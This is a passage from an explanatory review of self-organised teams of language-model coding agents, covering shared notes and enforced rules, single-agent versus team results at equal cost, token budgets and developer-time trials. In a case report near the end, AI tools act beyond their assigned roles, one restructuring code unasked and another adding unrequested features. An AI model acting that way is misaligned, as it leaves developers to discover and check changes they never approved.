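Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages by reading each other's code, notes and lock files, which is the only way the compiler team coordinated. Biologists call this stigmergy, as when an ant leaves a scent on its way back from food and other ants follow the trail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code repositories and task queues as examples for language-model agents.

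Cursor's July system used it too. Its agents maintained a folder called the Field Guide, and every new agent automatically received the folder's index. Agents could write what they liked within a length limit, but they were meant to record surprises so that later agents wouldn't waste time on them. Lin calls the results promising but doesn't measure the guide's effect separately.

In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT studied hundreds of agents without assigned roles in a simulated world, where the agents built devices from materials and wrote programs to control them. According to Envisioning's summary of the study, *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents gradually became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. They learned to reuse technologies mostly by observing existing devices, and less often from messages. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), Jones and Hauert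 also saw roles emerge among three agents that shared a store of slowly decaying text.

Neither experiment involved a shared codebase. Working together, the MIT agents built a wider and more resilient range of technologies than separate searches produced, but the separate searches remained competitive at finding the single strongest device. The second result may be more relevant to software teams, which usually have to deliver one working program. An agent can also build a new device without affecting the others, whereas a change to shared code can stop everyone's work.

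Agents can also ignore written notes. Relic, the system that Du and colleagues built, turns some notes into rules that the software enforces. Agents propose a rule after repeated problems. If it passes a check and gains approval, it applies to all agents, including those that join later. In one project, agents proposed that any change to an interface between parts of the program needed a comparison with the written specification and up-to-date test results. The rule took effect, and the agents revised it twice. It initially blocked one change that later went into the program.

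Teams did better on tests when software enforced the agents' rules than when the rules were only text. In 30 pairs of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, teams completed 22% of their groups of related tests with enforcement and 15% without it. New teams that inherited a fixed set of rules passed 41% of individual tests with enforcement, 35% with the same rules as text and 25% with no inherited rules.

Du and colleagues also compared Relic with simpler set-ups on 47 CooperBench tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. An ordinary pair of agents solved 13, a single agent solved 26 and a pair using Relic solved 28. The rules and the rest of Relic made up for what the pair had lost by working separately, but a two-task lead over the single agent is too small to show that two agents were better than one.

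## Whether a self-organised team beats a single agent, and at what cost

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it can score higher even if its members never communicate. A fair test therefore compares the team with its best member, and then with that member given the team's computing budget. Few of the systems described so far have been given the second comparison. MetaGen's token table omits single agents, and the $20,000 C compiler has no single-agent version to compare it with.

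### Why one agent should win on an equal budget

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set it out as follows. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. M can't contain any information about Y that C lacks, so

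I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal agent with access to C could write M itself and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done. It therefore can't do worse than the team.

Real models aren't ideal, though. They overlook details in long inputs, and a short message from another agent may be easier to use than the full text. The argument also treats C as fixed, whereas a coding agent, alone or in a team, gets new information whenever it runs a test.

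Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts. Each system got the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, and the best of five team designs, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. These teams had fixed designs and didn't write code, so the experiment supports the general argument but doesn't directly test self-organised coding.

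Talking also uses up a team's budget. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each agent's turn when K agents talk for T rounds:

(B − overhead) / (K · T),

where B is the total budget and the overhead is the instructions and message history. Suppose B is 20,000 and each agent has an overhead of 500. Four agents talking for two rounds have 2,250 tokens per turn, while a single agent has 19,500 for its one turn.

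### Teams that compromise with their experts

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams with no assigned roles. Four different models answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. The researchers deliberately mixed strong and weak models. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science, short facts and maths:

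| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | Team told which member to trust | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The researchers report that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their experts. The loss is measured against the last column, which assumes that somebody always picks a right answer if any member has one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. A developer can't choose that well in practice, and some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

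The teams scored only 0.5 to 10.5 points below the best single model, which is the more realistic comparison. With 100 questions, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, and only the MATH-500 gap is large enough to take seriously. But even after 16 turns of discussion, the teams did no better than the best model alone.

To find out why, Pappu and colleagues gave teams survival exercises from research on human groups. In one, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by usefulness. One agent received NASA's reasoning, and the others knew that this agent was the expert. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because spacesuits control temperature, but another agent suggested ranking it eighth as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more made significantly larger errors. Larger teams also did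 worse relative to their expert.

The researchers conclude that teams fail mainly because they don't defer to their expert, and less because they can't identify the expert. The survival exercises support this, since naming the expert barely helped. The benchmark results support it less well, because naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to a perfect choice on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500.

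Coding teams often consist of copies of one model, so no agent is a permanent expert. But an agent that has read a file or run a test knows something the others don't, and a compromise about what a function returns would be harmful.

### Teams that learn how to organise

Some of the same researchers later got a much better result. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, let a team of three models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, learn from practice before the test:

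1. The team tried 15 competition maths problems, starting with separate answers, two rounds of debate and a vote.
2. o3-mini read the discussions and proposed changes to the team's roles, to who spoke when and to what each member could see.
3. The team tried each new strategy. If it solved the problem it was designed for, the researchers tried it on five others.
4. The researchers kept ten strategies that complemented one another and froze them.
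5. On each new problem, the team ran all ten strategies, and o3-mini chose the answer with the best written reasoning.

One strategy asks the members to propose different methods, split them up and compare the results. Another has o3-mini and Claude check DeepSeek's disputed steps without DeepSeek. A model wrote the roles, but mostly before the task arrived, so the team still had to work out how to divide each new problem.

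The table shows average scores on five maths and physics benchmarks:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8% |
| Best member, ten answers and a vote | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role at about the team's budget | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Full team | 66.7% |

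Extra compute accounts for about 10 of the team's 18-point lead over its best member, but an 8-point lead remains at equal compute. The team also scored higher than always picking the best of its members' separate answers would have, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. On one such problem, o3-mini used the right approach but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked it.

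However, three copies of o3-mini did worse than one o3-mini playing every role. The advantage at equal compute therefore seems to depend on combining different models, so it may not apply to the many coding teams that run on one model. A second team, which learned from 25 science questions, scored 72.8% on three other benchmarks. One of its members playing every role scored 72.1%, and the difference could easily be noise.

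The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both used GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and in both the teams scored lower than a perfect choice of member would have. Their results differ mainly on maths, where the earlier teams did worst and the later team did best. The later team had practised, tried each problem in ten ways and used a judge instead of a vote. Its members were also different models, so the studies can't show how much each of these changes helped.

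### Recognising the right answer

Pappu and colleagues looked for what distinguished the benchmarks where their teams gained most over their best member. They showed ten outside models pairs of solutions written by a team, one right and one wrong, and asked them to pick the right one. The teams' gains were largest on benchmarks where the outside models picked correctly most often.

The rank correlation was 0.90. To calculate it, you rank the eight benchmarks once by how easy the right solutions were to recognise and once by how much the team gained. If d is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and n is the number of benchmarks, the correlation is

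1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, while swapping four separate pairs of neighbours among the eight benchmarks, for example, would give 0.90. The relationship is strong, but the researchers noticed it only afterwards and didn't test whether making answers easier to recognise would improve a team.

Still, programming with good tests plausibly suits self-organised teams better than most tasks do. The second team produced at least one right answer to 87.9% of the questions, but chose a right one for only 72.8%. Good tests would help a coding team avoid this loss by letting it run its candidate programs and discard those that fail.

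That is an inference, since neither study included coding. The 0.90 also refers to the gain over the best member working normally, not the gain at equal compute. Mediratta and colleagues found that tests help single agents too. A team with good tests may therefore beat a single attempt without beating a single agent that has the same tests and budget.

Without tests, a team can use agreement as a guide. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, have four agents answer separately. The system turns each answer into a list of numbers, as MetaGen does with role descriptions, and scores each agent by

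contribution = cos(r, r_avg),

where r is the agent's list, r_avg is the average of all four lists, and cos is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. Agents with higher scores send their answers to lower-scoring agents with similar answers, which then revise their own. After up to three rounds, the system picks the answer closest to a weighted average.

This works if agents that are right give the same answer and agents that are wrong give different ones. Suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. Two agents then agree on the right answer 16% of the time and on a wrong one 6% of the time. But if there are only two wrong answers, with chances of 50% and 10%, the agents agree on a wrong answer 26% of the time, and the system would spread the more common mistake.

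On maths and knowledge questions, using a self-organised team instead of a single agent raised a small model's average score from 41.2% to 45.1%. With a much larger model from the same family, the score rose only from 67.8% to 69.0%. The single agent answered once in these comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the team's extra attempts.

Similar text is also a poor sign that code is correct. Two versions of the odd-number function that differ only in whether they count from 0 or 1 look almost identical, but one of them is wrong. FunCoder compares what programs do when they run, which is more suitable.

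### A manager for a single model

The best evidence on coding in this group of studies comes from *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simple manager and its workers on 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The manager and workers are the same model, and each call starts with no memory of earlier calls. They communicate through files containing the plan, notes and current program.

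The manager writes a plan and three to six tasks. One worker brainstorms without writing a solution. The manager then repeatedly picks a task, and a new worker carries it out and updates the program and notes. For 73 of the problems, the system also runs the program on the public sample tests and reports any failure to the manager. The process runs for at most ten rounds.

Gao and colleagues wrote the prompts for the manager and workers and fixed the order of steps. The model decides what the tasks are, which comes next and whether to finish early. This is a limited form of self-organisation, with only one worker active at a time.

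The main experiment ran each set-up five times. Costs are for one pass through all 100 problems:

| Model | Alone | Cost alone | With manager | Cost with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | $0.41 | 81.2% | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | $3.41 | 88.0% | $11.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | $18.95 | 92.4% | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | $2.73 | 93.0% | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | $3.46 | 92.0% | $15.43 |
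| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | $61.11 | Not tested | Not tested |

The manager roughly tripled the number of output tokens on average. Even so, GPT-5.6 Terra with a manager cost less than a fifth as much as Claude Fable 5 and came within 2.4 points of its score, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a developer choosing between the two, Terra with a manager looks like good value.

But DeepSeek alone scored slightly higher than managed Terra and cost less than a third as much. Choosing DeepSeek would have saved the developer more than organising Terra differently.

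The experiment also gave the two approaches unequal budgets. A single call had one attempt and no test results, while the managed version had several attempts and often test feedback. For about $10, Terra could have written three separate programs for each problem and used the public tests to choose between them. Gao and colleagues didn't try this, so their experiment doesn't show that organisation alone produced the gains.

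Some of the gain came from avoiding endless reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B reached its output limit in 150 of 500 attempts and produced no code in 35. The managed version solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 of its 25.6-point gain. In one attempt, the model repeated the same sentence 7,743 times. Splitting the work into shorter calls, with notes between them, prevents one such loop from using the whole budget.

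Other models gained nothing. In single runs with an earlier version of the system, Kimi-K3 scored 86% with or without a manager when it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off and a large output limit, Qwen3.6-35B scored 35% without a manager and 27% with one. On one problem, its brainstorming worker found the method that had worked for the single call, but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower one. Another worker then added a bug.

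These figures are corrected for two faults that Gao and colleagues found in the benchmark's grader. It rejected correct programs that read their input in a particular way, and it accepted only one answer for four problems that have several valid ones. Fixing both faults raised managed Terra's score from 72.6% to 88.0% and Claude Fable 5's from 87.4% to 90.4%, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.8 percentage points to 2.4.

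### Whole programs at equal cost

Contest problems are short, so they leave out much of what might make a team useful. Lyu and colleagues let a main agent divide a whole program among subagents as it liked. They compared the team's scores with a single agent's, both at equal cost and at the end of each run. On randomly drawn tasks, the single agent did as well as the team or better for the same money. This result comes closest to answering the question for coding, and it counts against using a team by default.

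Teams gained more on hard tasks, but partly because single agents stopped too soon. One task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, with a working copy of the original to run. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests, and a team passed 77%. When the researchers told the single agent to explore the original program's behaviour before writing anything, it passed 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

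On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues made both the team and the single agent continue for up to 20 hours of agent time. The team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, unless the team broke its own code. But these long team runs cost about $500 each on average, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent treated the task as finished. Teams may therefore be worth paying for on a few difficult programs where a single agent has stopped making progress.

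Teams don't have a clear advantage in reviewing code either. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared teams with single agents at writing review comments and improving code in response. The single agents did about as well, and sometimes better.

### The cost of reading everyone's work

Agents that take turns, as in the Sequential protocol, have to read more and more. Suppose there are N agents, each with a prompt of p tokens and an output of o tokens. The first agent reads p tokens, the second reads p + o, and the last reads p + (N − 1)o. The total input is

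Np + o(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = Np + oN(N − 1)/2.

Total output is the number of agents times the length of each agent's output. With a 1,000-token prompt and 2,000-token outputs, four agents read 16,000 tokens and write 8,000, while sixteen agents read 256,000 and write 32,000. Four times as many agents therefore write four times as much but read sixteen times as much.

One coding team also used most of its tokens on reading. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that input made up 53.9% of the tokens ChatDev used per task, visible output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%.

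However, input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, and repeated input can be cheaper still. *Delegent* (2026) uses prices per million tokens of $2 for new input, $0.10 for input the provider has recently processed and stored, and $10 for output. At these prices, the sixteen agents would cost $0.83 if all their input were charged as new. If the provider charged the stored price for everything an earlier agent had already read, only 31,000 input tokens would be new and the total would fall to about $0.40. The discount usually requires the text to be identical from the beginning, so starting each agent's input with a different role prompt could lose it.

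The formula also applies to a single agent that works in N steps and rereads its whole history each time, because the extra input comes from the rereading, whether one agent does it or sixteen. A team can avoid this by keeping a summary of limited length, as Gao and colleagues' system does with its plan and notes. If the summary has at most s tokens, the total input is at most N(p + s), which grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But a summary can omit something that a later agent needs.

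### Wasted tokens

Some of what agents read and write is unnecessary. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) counts content as waste if it could be removed without losing useful work, such as a plan that an agent restates before every step. It treats detours separately, because an agent may find out only afterwards that a line of work was unnecessary.

*Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent systems for reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of these tokens were background text sent to agents that didn't use it. An agent that can choose what to read may avoid some of this waste, but it also risks missing something important.

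In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 attempts by coding agents to fix problems in real Python projects. They counted how often the agents reread code, wrote nearly the same script again, or reran a test without changing the program. In one successful repair, Claude Code wrote four similar test scripts and ran one test incorrectly eight times, getting the same error each time. This repetition and the rereading of code accounted for 17% of the task's cost.

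Delegation caused some of the waste. About half of Claude Code's rereading involved code that one of its subagents had already read. Subagents return summaries, so the main agent often has to reopen the file to see the exact lines.

Teams aren't necessarily more wasteful than single agents, though. The three habits accounted for 6.9% of Claude Code's costs, but 21% to 23% of the costs of Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler single-agent system. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Claude Code's better tools for reading and editing files. A developer comparing two products could easily mistake the effect of such tools for the effect of teamwork.

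The researchers also tried to reduce the waste by giving agents written advice. Advice that an agent derived from earlier runs cut costs by up to 22%, but it tended to be too specific to those runs. The researchers' own advice was more general and cut costs by 8% to 42%.

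## How much developer effort is saved, and how much is moved

Extra tokens are worth paying for if they save enough of a developer's time. Studies of agent teams mostly measure whether the code works, so much of the evidence about time comes from studies of AI coding tools in general.

### What researchers count instead of hours

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 peer-reviewed studies and 40 blog posts, preprints and other informal sources. It lists 37 benchmarks and five metrics. The metrics are pass@k, a rate of logical errors, a code quality score, and two measures of how often the code is secure or vulnerable, and none of them measures how much time people spend.

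Rasheed and colleagues looked for the same twelve items in each of the 114 sources. Human time wasn't one of them, so a study could have recorded hours without the review showing it. MetaGPT is among the systems they reviewed, and its developers counted the manual corrections that each program needed, so the review's list of metrics omits at least one relevant count.

Only 29 of the 114 sources in the review gave any reason for using agent teams, and only one of them, a 2025 post on the blogging site Medium, gave "reduction of human effort". Four others mentioned agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, but that does not establish how long a person spends on them.

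The closest to a direct measure of saved effort comes from MetaGen, the system whose Architect writes extra roles for each task. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against "manual prompt size", the amount of text written by a person, on HumanEval and on the general-knowledge test MMLU. They report that MetaGen scored higher than the alternatives with the same amount of hand-written text, and came close to its best score with much less of it. Its advantage was largest when people had written little. In their discussion, they give only the direction of these effects, not the number of words saved or the accuracy at each prompt size.

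The result is plausible, because an Architect has the most to add when the developer has written the least. But prompt length is a poor measure of the hours a developer spends. A developer can paste in a thousand words from an old project in a minute, or spend a day testing two sentences. Changing a word or two in the instructions for Cursor's planners made their plans more ambitious. Prompt length also excludes the effort of operating the system. If the roles differ from task to task, a developer who investigates a failure may each time have to read new prompts that nobody wrote by hand.

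### A simple account of effort

A developer's total effort can be put on one scale by spreading the authoring effort over all the tasks that reuse it:

effort per task = A/N + S + M + V + R.

Here A is the authoring effort, N is the number of tasks, and the other terms are the average time per task spent specifying the work (S), supervising the agents (M), reviewing the result (V) and repairing it (R). Self-organisation saves effort overall only if it lowers A/N by more than it raises S + M + V + R.

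Suppose again that letting agents choose their roles saves the developer ten hours (600 minutes) of role design, but adds 5 minutes of review to each task. The extra review uses up the time saved after 600/5 = 120 tasks. Over 200 tasks, the saving is 600/200 = 3 minutes per task, so the developer loses a net 2 minutes on each one.

The balance also depends on how often the fixed roles need changing and on how well the agents choose. All the numbers in this table are invented:

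| Case | Role design saved per task | Extra operating effort per task | Net result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 30 min | 5 min | 25 min saved |
| 120 tasks | 5 min | 5 min | Even |
| 200 tasks | 3 min | 5 min | 2 min lost |
| 200 tasks; fixed roles would need an hour of revision every 25 tasks | 5.4 min | 5 min | 0.4 min saved |
| 200 tasks; self-chosen roles also cut repair by 4 minutes | 3 min | 1 min | 2 min saved |

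Self-organisation therefore seems most useful for short projects and for work that keeps changing. A team that does the same kind of task every day seems to gain the least from it, because its developer can design the roles once and reuse them for years.

Repair is the hardest term to estimate because a few bad failures can account for most of it. If one extra task in 50 goes wrong and takes four hours to fix, the average rises by 4.8 minutes per task, almost as much as the 5 minutes of extra review in the example. But the developer would notice nothing unusual on the other 49 tasks and might conclude that the new system was saving time.

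Saving ten hours is realistic only for a developer who would otherwise have designed a team of agents from scratch, and many developers would save far less. ChatDev and HALO both come with ready-made prompts, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on operating effort.

### Was the saved writing useful?

The example assumes that the ten hours of role design would have improved the code. If role design doesn't improve the code, a developer can save the same ten hours by skipping it, without a self-organised system.

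The best tests of hand-written instructions concern project files rather than roles. Many coding tools read a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe the codebase and how to work on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files with four combinations of coding tool and model, on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a file. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file.

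The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the models' files lowered it by 2%, but neither difference from having no file was statistically significant. Costs rose by up to 19% with the developers' files and by 23% with the models' files. On 300 tasks from more popular projects, the models' files again made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20%.

The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which cost money, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. Overviews of the codebase didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

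This study gives a mild reason for caution about letting models write roles. The agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the models' files, and using a stronger model to write the file didn't consistently help. Models may be just as poor at writing instructions for a team of agents. But each agent attempted each task only once per kind of file, and a role prompt written for one task is different from a general guide to a project.

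Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length in files that ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, although *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros, 2026) cites their work as showing that overly detailed files reduce success. Their results support leaving out text that doesn't help, mainly because it costs money and takes time to write.

A smaller study reached a similar result with newer models. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave real tasks from three projects to Claude Code and Codex, with three attempts per task. Claude Code solved 53% without any project instructions and 56% with the full file in its prompt. Codex solved 59% without instructions and 57% with the full file. With only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, the experiment couldn't reliably detect even a fairly large effect. Khatri also found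 that attempts that nearly succeeded had mostly failed for lack of skill rather than information. In one, the task called for code that refreshes a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure.

The 248-word instruction file for a compiler named opshin contained one sentence that may still have been worth writing, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt and took about 34 minutes, compared with 3.7 times and about 45 minutes without it. This comparison covers only five tasks, so the difference could be chance. In another project, whose file was five times as long, Claude Code was slightly slower with the instructions than without them. Word count may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful writing a developer has done.

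Unlike project files, role prompts divide the work between agents. When ChatDev's agents had no role prompts, far fewer of their programs ran. Role text can matter, at least with 2023 models, so developers can't assume they can leave it out as safely as an overview of the codebase.

The prompts for a team of agents can also take a long time to get right. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, note that small changes in wording can alter an agent's behaviour, and that each agent passes its mistakes on to the next. They rate a team by giving every agent and every hand-off between agents a score from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores together. Three agents in a line have two hand-offs, so if all five scores are 0.9, the team's score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A developer who improves one prompt may also make the next hand-off worse, so improving the prompts one at a time isn't enough. With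 K versions of the prompt for each of N agents, there are K^N combinations to consider, or 1,024 for five agents with four versions each.

MAPRO does this search automatically. It takes an existing team and writes variants of each agent's prompt. A model estimates the scores, and an algorithm picks the combination of prompts whose scores have the highest product. The team then tries that combination on practice tasks, and each agent reports faults in the work it received. MAPRO uses these reports to write new variants, and repeats the process until the results stop improving. In reported tests, it outperformed hand-written teams on maths, question answering and code.

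A developer can keep fixed roles and let software do much of the tuning, which weakens the case for self-organisation as a way to save authoring effort. The developer would still have to design the team, write a basic prompt for each agent and collect practice tasks with checkable results.

### Trials of developers' time

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to find out whether a tool saves time. In an early trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

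The tools in that trial are now far out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The last column of the table shows how long a task would take with AI if it took an hour without:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Plausible range | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 min |
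| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 min |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 min |

Both ranges in the second trial include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. It thinks the true saving is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the most enthusiastic users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

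Neither trial tested a designed team of agents, with either fixed or self-chosen roles. In the first, developers mostly used the editor Cursor with a single Claude model. In the second, some developers ran several agents at once, but the trial compared work with and without AI, not different ways of organising agents.

Developers with several agents also had trouble recording their time, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a team of agents takes 40 minutes on a task, and the developer spends 10 of those minutes on it and 30 on another job. The elapsed time is 40 minutes, but the operating effort is 10. If the developer then needs 5 minutes to remember what the other job was about, those minutes are also part of the effort of running the agents, but a task-by-task record would probably count them toward the other job.

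METR has suggested assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, and letting participants handle several tasks at once. The same design could compare agent teams with fixed roles to teams with self-chosen roles. Developers would be randomly assigned to use one kind of team and would record the time they spend setting up, specifying, supervising, reviewing and repairing.

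### Work that moves to reviewers

A developer's own time record can omit work that falls to someone else, such as the colleague who has to approve the code. Michels and colleagues describe data from Faros AI, a company that tracks how software teams work. By May 2026 the data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a set of changes submitted for approval) had all grown several times faster than those gains.

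More code means more reviewing and more bugs, even if its quality stays the same. But the extra volume can't explain why incidents per pull request rose, unless the pull requests also got bigger. So later repairs probably offset some of the effort saved in writing code.

This isn't necessarily a net loss, because a large percentage rise in a small task can add less time than a small percentage fall in a large task saves. If a developer codes for 20 hours a week and AI cuts this by 10%, it saves two hours. A colleague who spends four hours a week on reviews would have to spend 50% more time on them to cancel that saving. The Faros figures come from the company's own customers rather than a randomised trial, and they don't distinguish between fixed and self-chosen roles.

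Self-organised teams could make this shift larger. Lyu and colleagues saw a team split a program across 22 files when a single agent had put it all in one. A reviewer might find the 22 files easier to understand, or might need longer to learn how they fit together. Pass rates and token counts don't show which is true.

### Supervising several agents at once

In another analysis from February, METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the person spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13.

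The person with the highest savings figure had 2.3 main agents running at once on average, and the other six had between 1.05 and 1.5. The main agents could start subagents, so these teams were partly self-organised, but the analysis doesn't compare them with fixed-role teams. It also can't show that running more agents caused the savings, since the most skilled user may also have run the most agents.

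METR treats the figures as a loose upper limit. People use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, and saving five hours on a tool nobody needed is worth less than five hours of a developer's time. The savings also apply only to work done with the agents, so someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall.

The method also probably undercounts supervision and review, because it counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A developer who read the agents' code for half an hour without typing would add little or nothing to the total. The undercount matters most for teams of agents, which are meant to let the developer type less and only check the result.

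The analysis handles authoring effort better, because it counts the time staff spent setting up subagents or writing instructions for them as time spent but not as finished work. However, it combines that time with everything else, so it can't show how much of it a self-organised team would save.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' effort with Codex. Without AI, engineers would have built less or something different, so the time needed to reproduce all their output by hand overstates the time they saved.

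Asking developers isn't a good substitute for measurement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value, possibly because they remembered the developers in the first trial, who felt faster but were getting slower. The survey covers AI tools in general, not any particular way of assigning roles.

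### Two projects in detail

Case reports can show how time was spent on a project, but not how long the project would have taken with a different team. Carlini's account of the C compiler is of little help here because it leaves out how many hours he worked on the compiler.

*Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) reports the hours that Zehentleitner and seven agents spent building an application that answers questions about a user's documents and turns them into reports, quizzes and audio. The project took 78 hours from the first saved change to handover. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 of those hours on planning, decisions, feedback and testing. The agents worked for 138.5 hours in total, or about six hours for each hour of his.

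The roles were partly fixed. Six agents each owned one part of the program. The seventh wrote none of the application's services. It decided which of the six should handle each request, and reviewed and merged their work. Zehentleitner says this meant he didn't have to remember which agent was responsible for what. The coordinating agent therefore took over much of the supervising described above.

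The agents must have done most of the reviewing too. They produced about 81,000 lines of code in more than 650 pull requests, so even if Zehentleitner had spent all 24 hours on reviews, he would have had little more than two minutes for each one. He tried out the finished application instead, and found faults the tests had missed. One chart drew on sources he had deselected, and some paragraphs in reports had not gone through the step meant to verify them.

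His 20 to 24 hours are not much time for a program of that size. But they exclude maintenance after the handover, and he doesn't separate authoring from operating effort. He also had no comparison, such as one agent working through the same plan, so the report can't show how much of the saving came from using a team.

Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros describe a smaller project in which a person assigned all the roles. They used three AI tools to build a desktop program that draws charts of climate data. One tool was to design and build the program, the second to analyse it and write documentation, and the third to restructure the code. While analysing the design, the second tool also restructured the code. The developer accepted this and gave the third tool a smaller job, writing date checks and tests.

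Enforcing the original roles would have created more work for the developer. The third tool had no information about the analysis, so the developer would have had to give it the relevant files, describe what the second tool had done, and check that the two tools' work was consistent. A strict division of roles can add work at every hand-off, on top of the time it takes to design the roles. Letting an agent keep a task it already has the context for avoids this hand-off work.

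The tools created other work unrelated to who chose the roles. The second tool failed twice to produce a file of sample data because it tried to use functions that weren't available, and succeeded only after the developer added explicit prohibitions to the prompt. The first tool didn't use the date format it was given, which led to an extra round of validation. It later added features beyond the original requirements, including adjustable chart smoothing and image export, which somebody also has to check.

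## What control the developer gives up, and how some of it can be kept

In the climate-chart project, a tool made changes the developer had not planned, and the developer could decide whether to accept them only afterwards. Agents that choose their own roles are likely to make more such changes. A developer who uses them gives up some ability to predict, inspect, restrict and correct what they do.

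Fixed roles set clear boundaries, so a developer can notice when a tester starts rewriting the program. They are also repeatable, because the same team handles every task. But fixed teams also fail often, partly because of how people wrote their roles.

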